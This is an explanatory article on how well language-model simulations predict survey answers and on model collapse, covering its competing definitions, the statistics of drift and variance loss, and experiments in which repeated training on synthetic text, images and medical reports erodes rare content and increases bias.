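If a demographic description produces stereotypes, a fuller account of the person might help. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to ask 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers have since rerun their simulations of the participants with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method matched a person's first answers to the survey.

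| What the prediction used | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With only a demographic description, the model did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview closed nearly half of the gap between that accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. Much of the benefit remained when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, with accuracy still at 67.1%.

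Simple baselines are important for interpreting such results. An earlier version of this study reported 85% accuracy, calculated by dividing the simulations' accuracy by people's own consistency. Always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% on that scale. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) criticises earlier work for often omitting such a comparison and scores every model against a simple statistical prediction from demographics.

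The fuller accounts also restored some of the lost variance, raising the standard deviation of the simulated answers from 70% of the real figure with demographics alone to 87% with interviews and surveys. The fuller accounts did not help predict behavior in games played for real money, where the simulated players stayed closer than real people to the choice that earns the most. Several of the researchers have a financial interest in simulation companies, though they founded those companies after the first analyses.

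Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a much smaller benefit. They simulated individual people using each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for simulations built from demographics. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The simulated averages were typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, which makes them roughly as accurate as a random sample of eight to ten people. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve them overall.

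The two studies tested the models on different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues mostly had them predict answers on subjects close to those the participants had already discussed. They estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, where the earlier answers helped less. Detailed first-hand data seem to improve a simulation mainly on questions related to those data.

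### Where simulated respondents help

The most favourable evidence for using language models as survey respondents comes from experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 476 effects. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. Many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results cannot fully explain its accuracy.

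A high correlation means that the model ranks effects well, but it would stay the same if every predicted effect were five times too large. Across five experiments, Park and colleagues' best simulations had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects but overstated them by a median factor of 4.9. The tendency to overstate effects varies. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, reanalysed two sets of experiments and found that GPT-4's estimate was larger than the human one in 68.4% of cases in one set and 52.9% in the other, where 50% would mean no tendency either way. Models also do worse at predicting interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but 47% of the interactions.

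A charity with fifty draft appeals could therefore reasonably use simulated donors to choose five to test on real donors. Simulated respondents can also help researchers find confusing questions before a survey goes out. They are a poor basis for deciding how many people to recruit, because their exaggerated effects and low variance both make the required sample look smaller than it is.

In the one direct comparison for elections, real polls were more accurate than simulated ones. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that across 14 US Senate races, simulated surveys typically missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.

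Simulated people are least informative when the true result would be surprising. Peng and colleagues tested whether simulated people, like real ones, tend to favour a preselected option. They did so strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not at all in a new one, which suggests that the model had learned the published result. A researcher who checks a famous finding on simulated people may therefore only recover what is already published. Simulations also cannot reflect how an event after the model's training has changed people's minds, unless someone supplies that information.

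Generating more simulated answers does not help, because the bias remains. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) bases the decision to trust, correct or abandon a simulation on human evidence about the specific question. If that evidence comes from a random sample, researchers can correct simulated answers with the same formula as model labels. The gain depends on the correlation *r* between simulated and real answers. With the best λ and an unlimited number of simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − *r*². At the average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, adding simulations to a survey of 1,000 real people would make it about as precise as a survey of 1,042. At a correlation of 0.6, the equivalent survey size would be about 1,560.

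## What model collapse means and why it happens

A model trained only on answers from simulated survey respondents would start from a narrower range of opinion than real people have, and might narrow it further. Researchers disagree about when such damage counts as model collapse.

### Eight definitions in three families

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Many of the papers never defined it, and some switched between several definitions.

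Three of the definitions concern test loss. The strictest counts any rise in the loss as collapse if training on real data alone would have avoided it. Other researchers require a catastrophic rise, often without saying how large. Still others require the loss to keep growing without limit from one generation to the next.

Four definitions concern the shape of the distribution. Its variance may shrink towards zero, so that the model's outputs become nearly identical. Its tail may disappear. It may lose one of its peaks, or *modes*, or blur two of them together. For example, a generator of animal pictures may stop drawing cats, or start drawing creatures that are half cat and half dog. Finally, the model may produce things that have no counterpart in the real data, which Schaeffer and colleagues call hallucinated data.

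The remaining definition is based on scaling laws, which describe the predictable rate at which a model's loss normally falls as its training set grows. Under this definition, a model has collapsed if synthetic data change that relationship, for example so that extra examples reduce the loss less than expected.

Researchers can describe the same result accurately and still disagree about whether it shows model collapse, because they define the term differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators, adding each model's pictures to the training data for the next. The models' error, measured as the statistical difference between generated and real pictures, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating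 data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In *early model collapse*, a model starts to lose information about the tail of the original distribution. In *late model collapse*, it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less variance. Their 2023 preprint also said that modes blur together in late collapse, but the *Nature* version leaves this out. Schaeffer and colleagues say the language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues fits neither stage neatly, because the loss rose and then levelled off. They think it counts as collapse mainly because later models wrote text that the original model would never have produced.

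Early collapse is easy to miss. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the usual validation scores stayed stable at first while the models' *predictive entropy* was already falling. Predictive entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible outcomes, so a fall means the probability is becoming concentrated on fewer of them.

### Similar problems with different causes

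*Mode collapse* usually refers to a failure within a single model. In one common design for image generators, one network generates pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The first network can succeed by generating only a few kinds of convincing picture. The missing kinds are still in the training data, so a better training method can recover them, whereas after model collapse they are missing from the data as well.

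*Catastrophic forgetting* occurs when a model learns something new and loses an older ability, as when a translation model does worse on everyday speech after training on legal contracts. This can happen even when the contracts are accurate and written by people. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, separate two forms of forgetting. The model either stops producing the old kind of output or still produces it in an altered form. Judging only by the model's output, both resemble model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues explain in their supplement that model collapse differs because the new data come from earlier models. They also distinguish model collapse, which can happen without an attacker, from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples.

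Preference training, in which developers reward a chatbot for answers that people like, can also reduce variety. Suppose a model opens its stories in three ways, equally often, and raters slightly prefer one of them. Training makes the favourite more likely, and with enough training the model will use it almost every time, even though the raters liked the other two nearly as much. This can happen in one round of training, without any later model learning from the output. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers should worry less about forecasts of catastrophic model collapse and more about the loss of diversity that is already happening. The two problems can combine, because a chatbot with a narrow range of answers is a poor source of training data for its successor.

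### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes *statistical approximation error* as the most important error behind model collapse. It arises because every sample is finite, and it would disappear with infinitely many examples. When a model generates 10,000 examples to train its successor, they cannot contain everything it has learned, so some of it is left out by chance.

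*Functional expressivity error* arises when a model cannot represent the shape of the data. Suppose real measurements form two equal groups, centred on −4 and +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A model that can only fit a single bell curve will centre it on 0. About 19% of its output will then fall between −1 and 1, where only about 0.1% of the real measurements lie. Training on more data would not fix this. If this were the only error, it would not grow after the first model, because the second model would learn from data that follows a single bell curve, which it can fit perfectly.

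*Functional approximation error* comes from the learning procedure. Many procedures penalise complicated solutions to stop a model from memorising noise, but the penalty can also weaken real but subtle patterns. A penalty that removed 2% of a pattern's strength in each generation would leave only 13% after 100 generations. In the supplement's analysis of a model of this kind, successive generations come to rely on fewer and fewer of the available mathematical components, even though each can draw infinitely many samples.

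A more powerful model does not necessarily make fewer errors overall, because it can fit both the true pattern and the noise more closely.

### How a rare event disappears

The effect of sampling is easiest to see in a hypothetical model that makes no other kind of error. This model copies the frequencies in its training data, then generates the entire training set for the next model.

Shumailov and colleagues describe each training set as a mixture of the newest model's output (a share α), the previous generation's data (β) and the original data (γ). Their derivations make the important assumption that the loop is closed, with β and γ set to zero, so each model trains only on the output of the one before it. The *Nature* article originally gave α and γ as zero, which would have excluded the newest model's output. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed the mistake.

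Suppose an event has a probability of 1%, and each model learns from 100 examples. The chance that the first sample does not contain the event is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

In that case the first model gives the event a probability of zero and will never generate an example of it, so no later model can learn about it.

Even if the event appears in the sample, its frequency may change. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains one example, an 18% chance that it contains two, and an 8% chance that it contains more. A model trained on a sample with two examples assigns the event a probability of 2% and generates it at that rate. Averaged over many chains of models, the frequency is still exactly 1%, although the event has already disappeared from more than a third of the chains.

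The losses are permanent, so they add up. The event has vanished from about 53% of chains after two generations and from about 84% after ten. In the chains where it survives to the tenth generation, it is on average about six times as common as it should be. The average over all the chains therefore stays correct, and checking only that average would not reveal the problem.

Eventually, 99% of chains lose the event. The frequency in a chain keeps changing until it reaches 0% or 100%, the only values that every new sample reproduces exactly. The average over all chains stays at 1%, so once every chain has reached 0% or 100%, 1% of them must be at 100% and the other 99% at 0%. Suresh and colleagues give the general result that an event with initial probability *p* disappears with probability 1 − *p*.

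Every chain ends with a model that produces the same event every time. The chance that a particular event is the one that survives equals its original frequency, so even a common event that starts at 60% has a 40% chance of eventually vanishing. The loss of rare events is early collapse, and the final state is an extreme form of late collapse.

The two stages can be many generations apart. Suresh and colleagues showed that if a word occurred λ times in the original data, the chance that the model can still generate it after *k* generations is at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*). For a word that occurred 1,000 times, the chance of losing it within 100 generations is less than 1 in 20,000. A word that occurred once has only about a 2% chance of surviving that long. A larger dataset makes any particular word more likely to survive, but even an enormous one contains many names, facts and phrases that occur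 only once or twice.

Unlike this simple copier, real language models usually give every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word can return by chance. But the slow rates that Suresh and colleagues found assume that each model learns the frequencies almost as well as possible, and a model that learns them less well may forget faster.

Calculations about rare events also need to count individual examples. When a sample should contain one example of a rare event on average, it matters whether it actually contains one or none, and a bell curve describes that poorly. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reports that exact counts capture changes in the tail that bell-curve approximations miss.

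### How a bell curve drifts and shrinks

The standard example for continuous quantities, such as height, is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance σ². Each generation draws 100 values from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these to define the next curve. Two things go wrong at the same time.

The mean *drifts*. The average of 100 values misses the mean of the curve they came from by a random amount, whose expected square is σ²/100. The next generation treats this slightly wrong mean as correct and adds a miss of its own. The misses are equally likely to go in either direction, so they partly cancel, but nothing pulls the mean back to where it started. With *M* samples in each generation, the result after *t* generations is

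expected squared drift = σ² × *t*/*M*

After 100 generations with 100 samples each, the expected squared drift equals the original variance.

The variance *shrinks*, even though each estimate of it is right on average. An estimate from 100 values is typically off by about 14%. Suppose, for simplicity, that each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.14 or 0.86, with equal chances. The average factor is 1. But a rise followed by a fall leaves 1.14 × 0.86, or 98%, of the variance, and 50 rises and 50 falls leave about 37%. An exact calculation for the bell curve gives 36%, and the general rule is

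typical variance ≈ σ² × e^(−*t*/*M*)

"Typical" here means the median. After 100 generations, about a quarter of chains have a larger variance than the original, and a few have a much larger one. These few keep the average at σ² even though the variance shrinks in most chains.

Drift occasionally brings a model closer to the truth. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) derives the probability that a later model has a more accurate mean than the first model, which trained on real data. If the variance is known and every sample is the same size, the formula gives a 35% chance for the second model and about 6% for the hundredth. The chance is always below one half and does not depend on the sample size.

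The size of the damage, by contrast, depends on the ratio *t*/*M*. If each generation drew a million values instead of 100, then after 100 generations the mean would typically have moved by about 1% of a standard deviation, and the variance would have fallen by about 0.01%. A collapse like the one with 100 values would take about a million generations. So when a model trains on a very large dataset, sampling error can quickly remove the rarest items, but it cannot by itself explain a rapid collapse of the whole distribution. One of the other two kinds of error is a more likely cause.

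### Why the average error grows although every chain settles

Shumailov and colleagues proved that when the sample size stays fixed, the bell curve's expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit, and its variance falls to zero with probability 1. These results seem to conflict, because a curve with almost no variance can hardly move.

*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, shows how both can be true. Each step in the mean is proportional to the current standard deviation, so the steps get smaller as the curve narrows. With probability 1, the mean eventually settles, and the distance from the original distribution settles at a finite value. With large samples, half of all chains settle within about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from the true mean, and one in twenty settles more than 4.3 standard deviations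 away.

The average over all chains still grows forever because of rare extremes. In a few chains, the variance becomes very large, and the mean then takes very large steps. Over the generations, such chains become rarer but more extreme, and their effect on the average grows faster than their number falls.

Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 chains with 100 samples per generation, starting from a variance of 1. For simplicity, they held the mean fixed and estimated only the variance. After 500 generations, the variance was at or below 0.05 in more than 70% of the chains, but the largest variance was above 10,000. The average squared error was above 12,000, and a single chain contributed at least 10,000 of that.

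Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should describe collapse by its probability. Averages over thousands of chains are of limited use to a developer who will train only one. Ott prefers to study individual chains for a similar reason.

### What the definitions imply for one example

The bell curve is simple enough that all eight definitions can be tested on it. The table shows the results for a chain with 100 samples per generation. Error is the squared *Wasserstein distance*, which depends on how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

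| Definition of collapse | Does the bell curve collapse? |
|---|---|
| Any increase in error | Yes, on average, from the second generation |
| Catastrophic increase in error | Depends on the threshold; after 100 generations the expected error is nearly 100 times the first model's |
| Error that grows without limit | Yes for the average over many chains, no for any single chain |
| Variance that shrinks to zero | Yes in the long run, but a typical chain still has 36% of its variance after 100 generations |
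| Loss of the tail | Yes in most chains; at 36% of the variance, and with the mean in place, values more than two original standard deviations out fall from 4.6% to 0.09% of the output |
| Lost or blurred modes | Cannot happen, because there is only one peak |
| Hallucinated data | Strictly no, because a bell curve gives every value some probability; in practice yes, if the mean drifts far enough |
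| A changed scaling law | Arguably no; over a few generations, doubling every sample still halves the error, though the error is larger throughout |

Whether the same process counts as collapse therefore depends on the definition, the number of generations, and whether the researcher looks at one chain or many. A forecast that future models "will collapse" means little unless it specifies all three.

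### Is drift or shrinkage to blame?

Schaeffer and colleagues use the bell curve to criticise the way Shumailov and colleagues present their theorem. The *Nature* article introduces collapse as a loss of the tail and of variance, then proves that the expected distance from the original grows without limit. Readers could easily assume that the first causes the second. But for a bell curve with an original variance of 1, the squared Wasserstein distance is

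*d*² + (√*v* − 1)²

where *d* is the drift of the mean and *v* is the new variance. When *v* falls to zero, the second term is only 1. (Schaeffer and colleagues write that the second term goes to zero, which is a slip, but their argument requires only that it stays bounded.) Only drift can make the expected distance grow without limit.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes instead that drift and shrinkage contribute equally to the loss of information. It calls shrinkage a "silent killer" because it can happen without any obvious shift in the distribution.

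The two papers measure different things. A standard measure of lost information is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. From the model's curve to the original, it is

½*d*² + ½(*v* − 1 − ln *v*)

On average *d*² is *t*/*M*, so drift contributes *t*/(2*M*). The average of *v* stays at 1, so *v* − 1 averages zero. The average of −ln *v* is about *t*/*M*, so shrinkage also contributes *t*/(2*M*). After 100 generations with 100 samples each, each contribution is about 0.5. This also explains the paper's result that information is lost twice as fast when a model has to estimate the variance as when the variance is known. A known variance cannot shrink, so only drift contributes.

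The measures differ most when the variance is already small. Each further halving of the variance adds about 0.35 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence but hardly changes the Wasserstein distance, because the curve is already almost a single point.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that shrinkage does not explain the diverging distance, but shrinkage can still do substantial harm. Whether drift or shrinkage matters more depends on the use. Someone who needs an accurate average, such as next year's typical rainfall, should worry mainly about drift, while someone who needs variety or has to prepare for unusual floods should worry at least as much about shrinkage.

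### How fast the samples must grow

A chain can slow its own collapse by generating more data in each generation. The extra data contain no new information about the world. They only pass on what the previous model knew more faithfully. If generation *i* uses *Mᵢ* samples, the expected squared drift becomes

σ² × (1/*M₁* + 1/*M₂* + 1/*M₃* + …)

The drift stays bounded only if this sum does. Ott proves that the variance falls to zero if the sum grows without limit and otherwise has some chance of staying above zero. The table shows four schedules that all start with 100 samples.

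| Samples in generation *i* | Samples in generation 100 | Expected squared drift after 100 generations | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 σ² | None |
| 100 × *i* | 10,000 | 0.052 σ² | None |
| 100 × *i*² | 1,000,000 | 0.016 σ² | 0.016 σ² |
| Doubles each time | About 6 × 10³¹ | 0.020 σ² | 0.020 σ² |

This is why several papers state that samples must grow faster than linearly to prevent collapse. That rule is slightly too simple, because growth in proportion to *i* × log *i* is faster than linear, but the sum still has no limit. Ott lists this schedule among the safe ones, and his simulation seemed to confirm it. However, the sum grows so slowly that 2,000 generations could not have revealed the problem.

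The rule also describes what happens over infinitely many generations. With linear growth, the expected squared drift reaches σ² only after about 10⁴³ generations, so linear growth would prevent most of the damage from sampling in any chain that people could train. The limits in the table are not zero because even the fastest schedule cannot undo the errors of the first few generations, when the samples were small.

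All of this assumes that the errors in each generation are random. Xu and colleagues studied what happens when they also have a bias, so that each model tends to miss in the same direction. For a broad class of models whose estimates improve with sample size at the usual rate, they found that the requirement depends on how quickly the bias disappears as samples grow:

- If there is no bias, or if it shrinks at least as fast as 1/*M*, samples that grow in proportion to *i*^(1+*s*) are enough, for any *s* above zero.
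- If the bias shrinks only as fast as 1/√*M*, samples must grow faster than *i*².
- If the bias stays the same however large the samples are, no schedule prevents collapse.

They consider collapse prevented if a large enough first sample keeps the final model arbitrarily close to the truth, with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

To illustrate the effect of bias, Xu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating a mean. One averaged 100 values, and the other averaged 200 but added a small constant each time. Both methods had the same expected squared error in a single step, but over 100 generations the estimates with the added constant moved away from the true mean faster.

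A fixed bias is probably the case most relevant to real language models, because their training may favour common patterns however much text they see. If so, generating more text will not prevent collapse, and the bias has to be corrected from outside the chain. Outside data can also change the result when there is no bias. *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Borkar, 2025) shows that a chain behaves differently in the long run if an external source contributes samples, however few. For the bell curve, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that the estimates eventually recover the true mean and variance if models keep all earlier data and every new batch contains some fixed share of real examples, even if nobody can tell which are real.

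## Experiments that train each generation on the last one's output

Researchers train chains of real models to find out how quickly they degrade. The calculations for bell curves and word counts don't show this, because a real model makes several kinds of error at once. The results depend heavily on how much real data each generation is trained on. They also depend on how the models choose their words when they write the training data, though this gets less attention.

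### Wikipedia text and a small language model

The experiment that made model collapse famous used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it write the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of those articles. They trained the next model on these continuations, which made a dataset as large as the original. They repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole sequence five times. The prompts always came from the real articles, so some human text remained part of the process.

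With no original data in the training sets, the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the loss in performance was minor. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) estimates, from numbers read off the published graphs, that the initial jump in perplexity was 3.8 times as large without the retained data. However, the models that kept some real data also made ten passes over their training sets instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retained data.

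Even the larger loss, 28 points, was moderate. It raised perplexity from the first model's 34 to 62, well below the 115 that OPT-125m scored before training on any of these articles. Schaeffer and colleagues read a smaller loss from a graph in the 2023 preprint, where perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

Some of the text became stranger than these averages show. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled facts about church architecture. Given the same passage, model 5 listed languages, and model 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition was the cause by penalising repeated phrases, but the models then did even worse, with about twice the original perplexity.

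Part of the narrowing may come from *beam search*, the method the models used to generate text. It looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, which removes unlikely text from the next training set even if the model has learned every probability correctly. Beam search cannot be the only cause, because later models also generated some text that the first model would almost never have produced.

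### Faces and handwritten digits

Alemohammad and colleagues explicitly built the preference for likely output into their experiments with image generators. A setting in each generator let them imitate cherry-picking, in which people keep the pictures that look best. They trained every model from scratch, using 70,000 photographs of faces for one type of generator and 60,000 handwritten digits for another. They scored the results separately for quality (how realistic the pictures were) and diversity (how much of the real variety the pictures covered).

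In the first version of the loop, each model trained only on its predecessor's pictures. Without cherry-picking, both quality and diversity fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the generated faces grew stronger with each generation, and according to Rice University's account of the work, every generated digit was illegible by generation 20. With cherry-picking, nearly all the digits were still legible at that point, but diversity fell even faster. The generator had converged on a single version of each digit, a problem that someone inspecting the pictures one at a time would have missed.

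The other versions of the loop included real images. The same faults developed more slowly when the researchers kept the original photographs and added synthetic ones. When every generation received a fresh set of real images, the error settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was.

### Radiology reports

Rare cases matter more in medicine than in pictures of faces, and hospitals have begun using language models to draft notes that may later train other models. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what could happen if nobody checked those notes.

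Their largest experiment used 216,307 chest X-ray reports that radiologists at a Boston hospital had written between 2011 and 2016. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on the real reports and had it write the same number of synthetic ones. They then trained four more generations, each only on the reports written by the one before it.

Every generation started again from the original GPT-2. If the researchers had kept training the same copy, they could not have told whether the damage came from the synthetic reports or from the extra training, which can itself make a model forget. With the reset, only text passes from one generation to the next. *SIGMA* (2026) runs both designs side by side for this reason.

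The first model's reports contained 12,078 distinct words, not counting very common ones such as "the". By the last generation, about 200 remained. The average length of the section that He and colleagues measured hardly changed, from 39 words to 34, but its standard deviation fell from 34 to 7, and 95% of the reports followed one narrow template. They also searched the reports for ten conditions. Masses and nodules, which can be the first sign of lung cancer, had disappeared from the sample, as had fractures. What remained was mostly pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

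This is a much faster loss than the sampling errors in the bell-curve example would cause with 216,307 reports per generation. A likely reason is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely words. At temperature *T*, the ratio between two words' probabilities becomes

new ratio = (old ratio)^(1/*T*)

He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, a common choice because it makes text more coherent. Suppose "effusion" is 50 times as likely as "nodule" at some point in a report. At this temperature, the model will be about 270 times as likely to write "effusion". If the next model learns that ratio perfectly and writes at the same temperature, the ratio rises to about 2,900, and one generation later to about 90,000. The model also chose only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so many rare words could not be chosen.

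A smaller experiment supports this explanation. He and colleagues trained one chain on 5,000 synthetic reports per generation and another on a number that grew to 25,000. If the main problem had been chance omissions from small samples, the extra reports should have helped a lot. But the second chain's final vocabulary was only 84 words, compared with 62 for the first, and its perplexity on real reports was worse, at 347 compared with 212. The theory predicts this result when a bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

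### Models that see the X-ray

A model that writes reports from X-rays might resist collapse, because the images give it direct evidence of the patient's condition. He and colleagues tested this on 9,781 X-rays with R2GenGPT, which combines an image model with Meta's Llama 2. They trained each generation on the same real images, paired with the previous generation's reports.

The real images did not prevent the loss. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% at first to 0.9% in the last generation, which is fewer than 90 different reports for 9,781 X-rays. The rate of false reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" despite confirmed disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Although the images were still informative, training rewarded each model for matching reports that had less and less to do with them.

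The 40% figure is less certain than it looks, because some of the results for this model conflict. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of X-rays reported as showing a collapsed lung rose from 34% to 95%, while 95% of reports also called the image normal. The conflict may come from the counting software, which searched for the names of conditions and checked the 30 characters before each name for a negation. In a sentence such as "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "No" is more than 30 characters before the last condition, so a normal report could count as a collapsed lung. The sharp drop in the number of unique reports is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this kind of search.

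He and colleagues also trained image generators on 5,534 X-rays. In four generations, the share of synthetic patients who appeared to be male rose from 53% to 70%, and the synthetic patients' ages clustered around 60. The share of women shrank even though they were not a rare group and made up almost half of the original patients.

### What the physicians thought

Two physicians edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were fit to use, because word counts do not show whether a document is useful. Each of four generations had written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the physicians did not know which generation had written each summary.

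The physicians had to change 56.8% of the text from the first model, which had trained on real summaries. After one round of training on synthetic summaries, they had to change 65.4%, which is within the first result's margin of error (46.9% to 66.7%). After two and three rounds, they had to change an average of 87.6%, and less than 22% of the original wording remained.

He and colleagues conclude that the documents become clinically useless after two rounds. The decline is clear, but the model's output was poor to begin with, and a hospital would be unlikely to use a model that needs that much correction. A better model would have more quality to lose, and it might also lose it more slowly.

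In a related test, GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2, wrote discharge instructions from patients' diagnoses and medications. Practical advice, such as which symptoms mean a patient should return to hospital, fell from 7.9 phrases per 1,000 words to 1.2. The total number of medical terms more than tripled, but only because the instructions had become much longer.

### When the vocabulary grows

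He and colleagues repeated the loop with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients from a Beijing hospital. This time the vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456 distinct words.

The medical content still shrank. Terms for the subtypes of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, and names of procedures 62.9% less frequent. The new words were mostly irrelevant to medicine, but a misplaced word from another subject adds as much to a vocabulary count as the name of a drug. The model wrote 1,000 records per generation, so roughly 26 words per record that appear nowhere else would account for the whole increase. The original records averaged about 200 words.

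It is unclear why GPT-2 narrowed while Qwen3-8B drifted off topic. The two runs differed in model, data, language setting and amount of text. The researchers also set Qwen3-8B to avoid words it had already used, which encourages unusual ones. But Qwen3-8B's drift is probably not a fluke. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight models on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages, and three became incoherent within three generations. Two of the three were smaller Qwen models, whose text turned into lists of words and switched between languages. All three scored as almost perfectly diverse on a standard measure, because no two of their incoherent outputs were alike.

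### Why good scores can hide the damage

Test data held back from a synthetic dataset are synthetic too. In the smaller experiment by He and colleagues, the last model trained only on synthetic reports had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output, meaning it was almost certain of every next token. On real reports, its perplexity was 212. The model would have looked nearly perfect to a developer with only synthetic test data, because the text had become so uniform that it was easy to predict.

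Testing on real data solves that problem, and here it would have exposed the damage immediately. Perplexity on a separate set of 790 real clinical notes rose from 17 to 81 after one round of synthetic training, when the vocabulary had shrunk by only 4%. By the fourth round, perplexity had reached 787.

But the loss on real data is still only an average, so it can hide a decline on rare words. In a hypothetical test set where 1% of the words are rare medical terms, synthetic training could make the model much worse at those terms and slightly better at ordinary words, with little change in the average.

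| Words in the test set | Average loss before | Average loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Common words (99%) | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Rare medical terms (1%) | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| All words | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The overall loss improves slightly, although the model now gives the rare terms about 1/55 of their former probability. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend distinguishing the average loss from the *tail risk*, which is the average loss on rare cases alone. To measure the tail risk, someone must decide beforehand which rare cases matter and collect enough real examples of them.

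### Stereotypes

A model may deteriorate first in a behaviour that nobody is measuring. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender bias using 27,752 short professional biographies spread evenly over 28 occupations. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on these human-written biographies and then on five successive sets that it generated. For each synthetic biography, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real one and wrote the rest, so nearly half of the training text remained human.

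Proskurina and colleagues then gave the model a set of real biographies and asked it to choose between two similar occupations, such as nurse and physician, for each one. Their bias score, which is based on how much more often the model was right for one gender than for the other, rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. The model became better at recognising nurses if they were women and professors if they were men. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but only because they measured it on the text the model had just trained on.

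The researchers argue that bias rises before other abilities decline. The first round supports this, because the bias score rose to 15.8 while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But by the fifth round, the knowledge score had fallen from 42% to 32%, on a test where guessing scores about 25%, so the model had also degraded by ordinary standards.

The trend also depended on how the model wrote the biographies. When it received three complete examples instead of an opening, the bias score rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored no better than chance on the knowledge test and was noticeably worse at identifying occupations. The bias score may have fallen because the model was making more mistakes about both men and women, which would not be an improvement.

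When He and colleagues reset the model in each round, bias rose more slowly but still rose. The synthetic text therefore carries some of the bias by itself, and training the same model repeatedly adds to it.

### Which parts of a language disappear first

Linguists have studied a similar loop in people. In *iterated learning* experiments, one person learns an invented language and reproduces it from memory for the next person to learn. Rare and irregular forms tend to vanish along the chain because they are hard to learn from a few examples. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether language models follow the same pattern. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, for ten generations on 50,000 passages per generation. They reset the model for each generation and repeated each chain five times.

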